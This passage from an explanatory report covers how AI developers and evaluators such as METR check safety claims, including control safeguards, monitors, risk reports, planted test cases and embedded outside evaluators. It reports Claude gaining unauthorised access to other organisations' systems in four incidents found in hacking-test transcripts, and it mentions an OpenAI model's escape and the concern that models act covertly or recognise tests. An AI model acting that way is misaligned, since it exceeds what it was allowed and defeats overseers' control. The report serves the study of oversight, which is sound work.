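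A third design is to count real incidents and divide by the number of opportunities for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed.

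Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, but mostly because it includes many transcripts in which Claude probably had no chance to break into anything. The best denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had internet access and a reason to attack something. Planting fake incidents in the transcripts would also help, because Claude might consistently miss the same signs of trouble in another copy's work.

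Developers have used parts of all three designs, but mostly on systems under test:

| Design | Closest published use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off layers | OpenAI disabled some safeguards for UK AISI's testers | Didn't cover every combination or real customers |
| Planted cases | OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal review | The attackers were unusually active, and reviewers may have known about the test |
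| Incident counts | Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts | Many came from tests and training |

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was also a planted test, but it covered only the human approval step. No major developer seems to have published the results of an unannounced test that runs from the first filter to the final human decision. This is surprising, since planting a hundred cases would cost far less than a large red-teaming campaign.

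### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument about misbehaviour that has much in common with a safety case. It breaks the argument into numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment.

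Anthropic's safeguards for its internal agents include sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, reviews of code changes, and monitoring after the fact. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that these measures would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely and pervasively misaligned. It also acknowledges that its models could be better at acting covertly than it believes, could change suddenly as they grow, or could recognise tests more often than it thinks. In this report, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low".

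In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

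Anthropic and METR agreed on the rating but not on how well the evidence supported it. METR essentially accepted an inability argument but was unconvinced by the control argument. This is reassuring about the models Anthropic had in July but much less so about later ones, because an inability argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the safeguards work as well as before.

METR's review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not check the facts behind it. They described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR kept all of its conclusions.

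METR had other disagreements with Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the February report, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that this risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

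### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI wants to apply the same idea before a model is finished. It published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, when it had stopped training its most capable models after that month's escape. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

This goes further than the example for misuse, which begins with a finished model and a human attacker. During training, the model itself may be the threat, and it is still changing. The July incident shows why the argument should cover investigations, since OpenAI's staff had looked into earlier alerts without realising how serious they were.

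OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer can learn a lot about a pump from the record of thousands of similar pumps, but the record of one AI model may be a poor guide to a more capable successor. OpenAI expects the guidelines to change and is working on a framework to make them more formal. For now, they describe what a good argument should contain, but don't show that any training run is safe.

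### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Readers can't check most of these arguments because much of the evidence is secret. In October 2026, Anthropic responded by giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the METR employees publish but can require some redactions.

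OpenAI also let Rein and Kaufman read its internal code and its monitors' instructions during their three weeks there, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report, and METR later published a shorter account. In November, OpenAI announced longer arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

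| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Code, monitor instructions, documents and interviews | Internal report, then a public account |
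| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Within a scope agreed for each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

On paper, METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access, while OpenAI has brought in a wider range of organisations. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

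Even an evaluator with the right to publish may be unable to show readers its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. But readers still had to trust METR's judgement, although the assessment was meant to spare them from having to trust Anthropic's.

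Whether METR is independent enough to deserve that trust is disputed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. In September, after Anthropic first promised to embed evaluators, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would probably not count as independent under the legal rules for accountants who audit companies. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

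Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. METR can't stop a release or a training run. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss its examiners. The criticism is weaker on what METR is willing to say, since METR has said publicly more than once that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR's presence can also improve Anthropic's own checks, as when Anthropic found the fourth hacking incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

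Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should therefore work more like scientists, testing ideas about the risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the developers.

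Cotra accepts that companies will always need to keep some things secret, but many of the most useful figures would reveal little to a competitor. A company could publish how many planted cases its reviewers caught, what share of its agents' traffic it monitored and how long a safeguard had been off before anyone noticed, without explaining how it trains its models.
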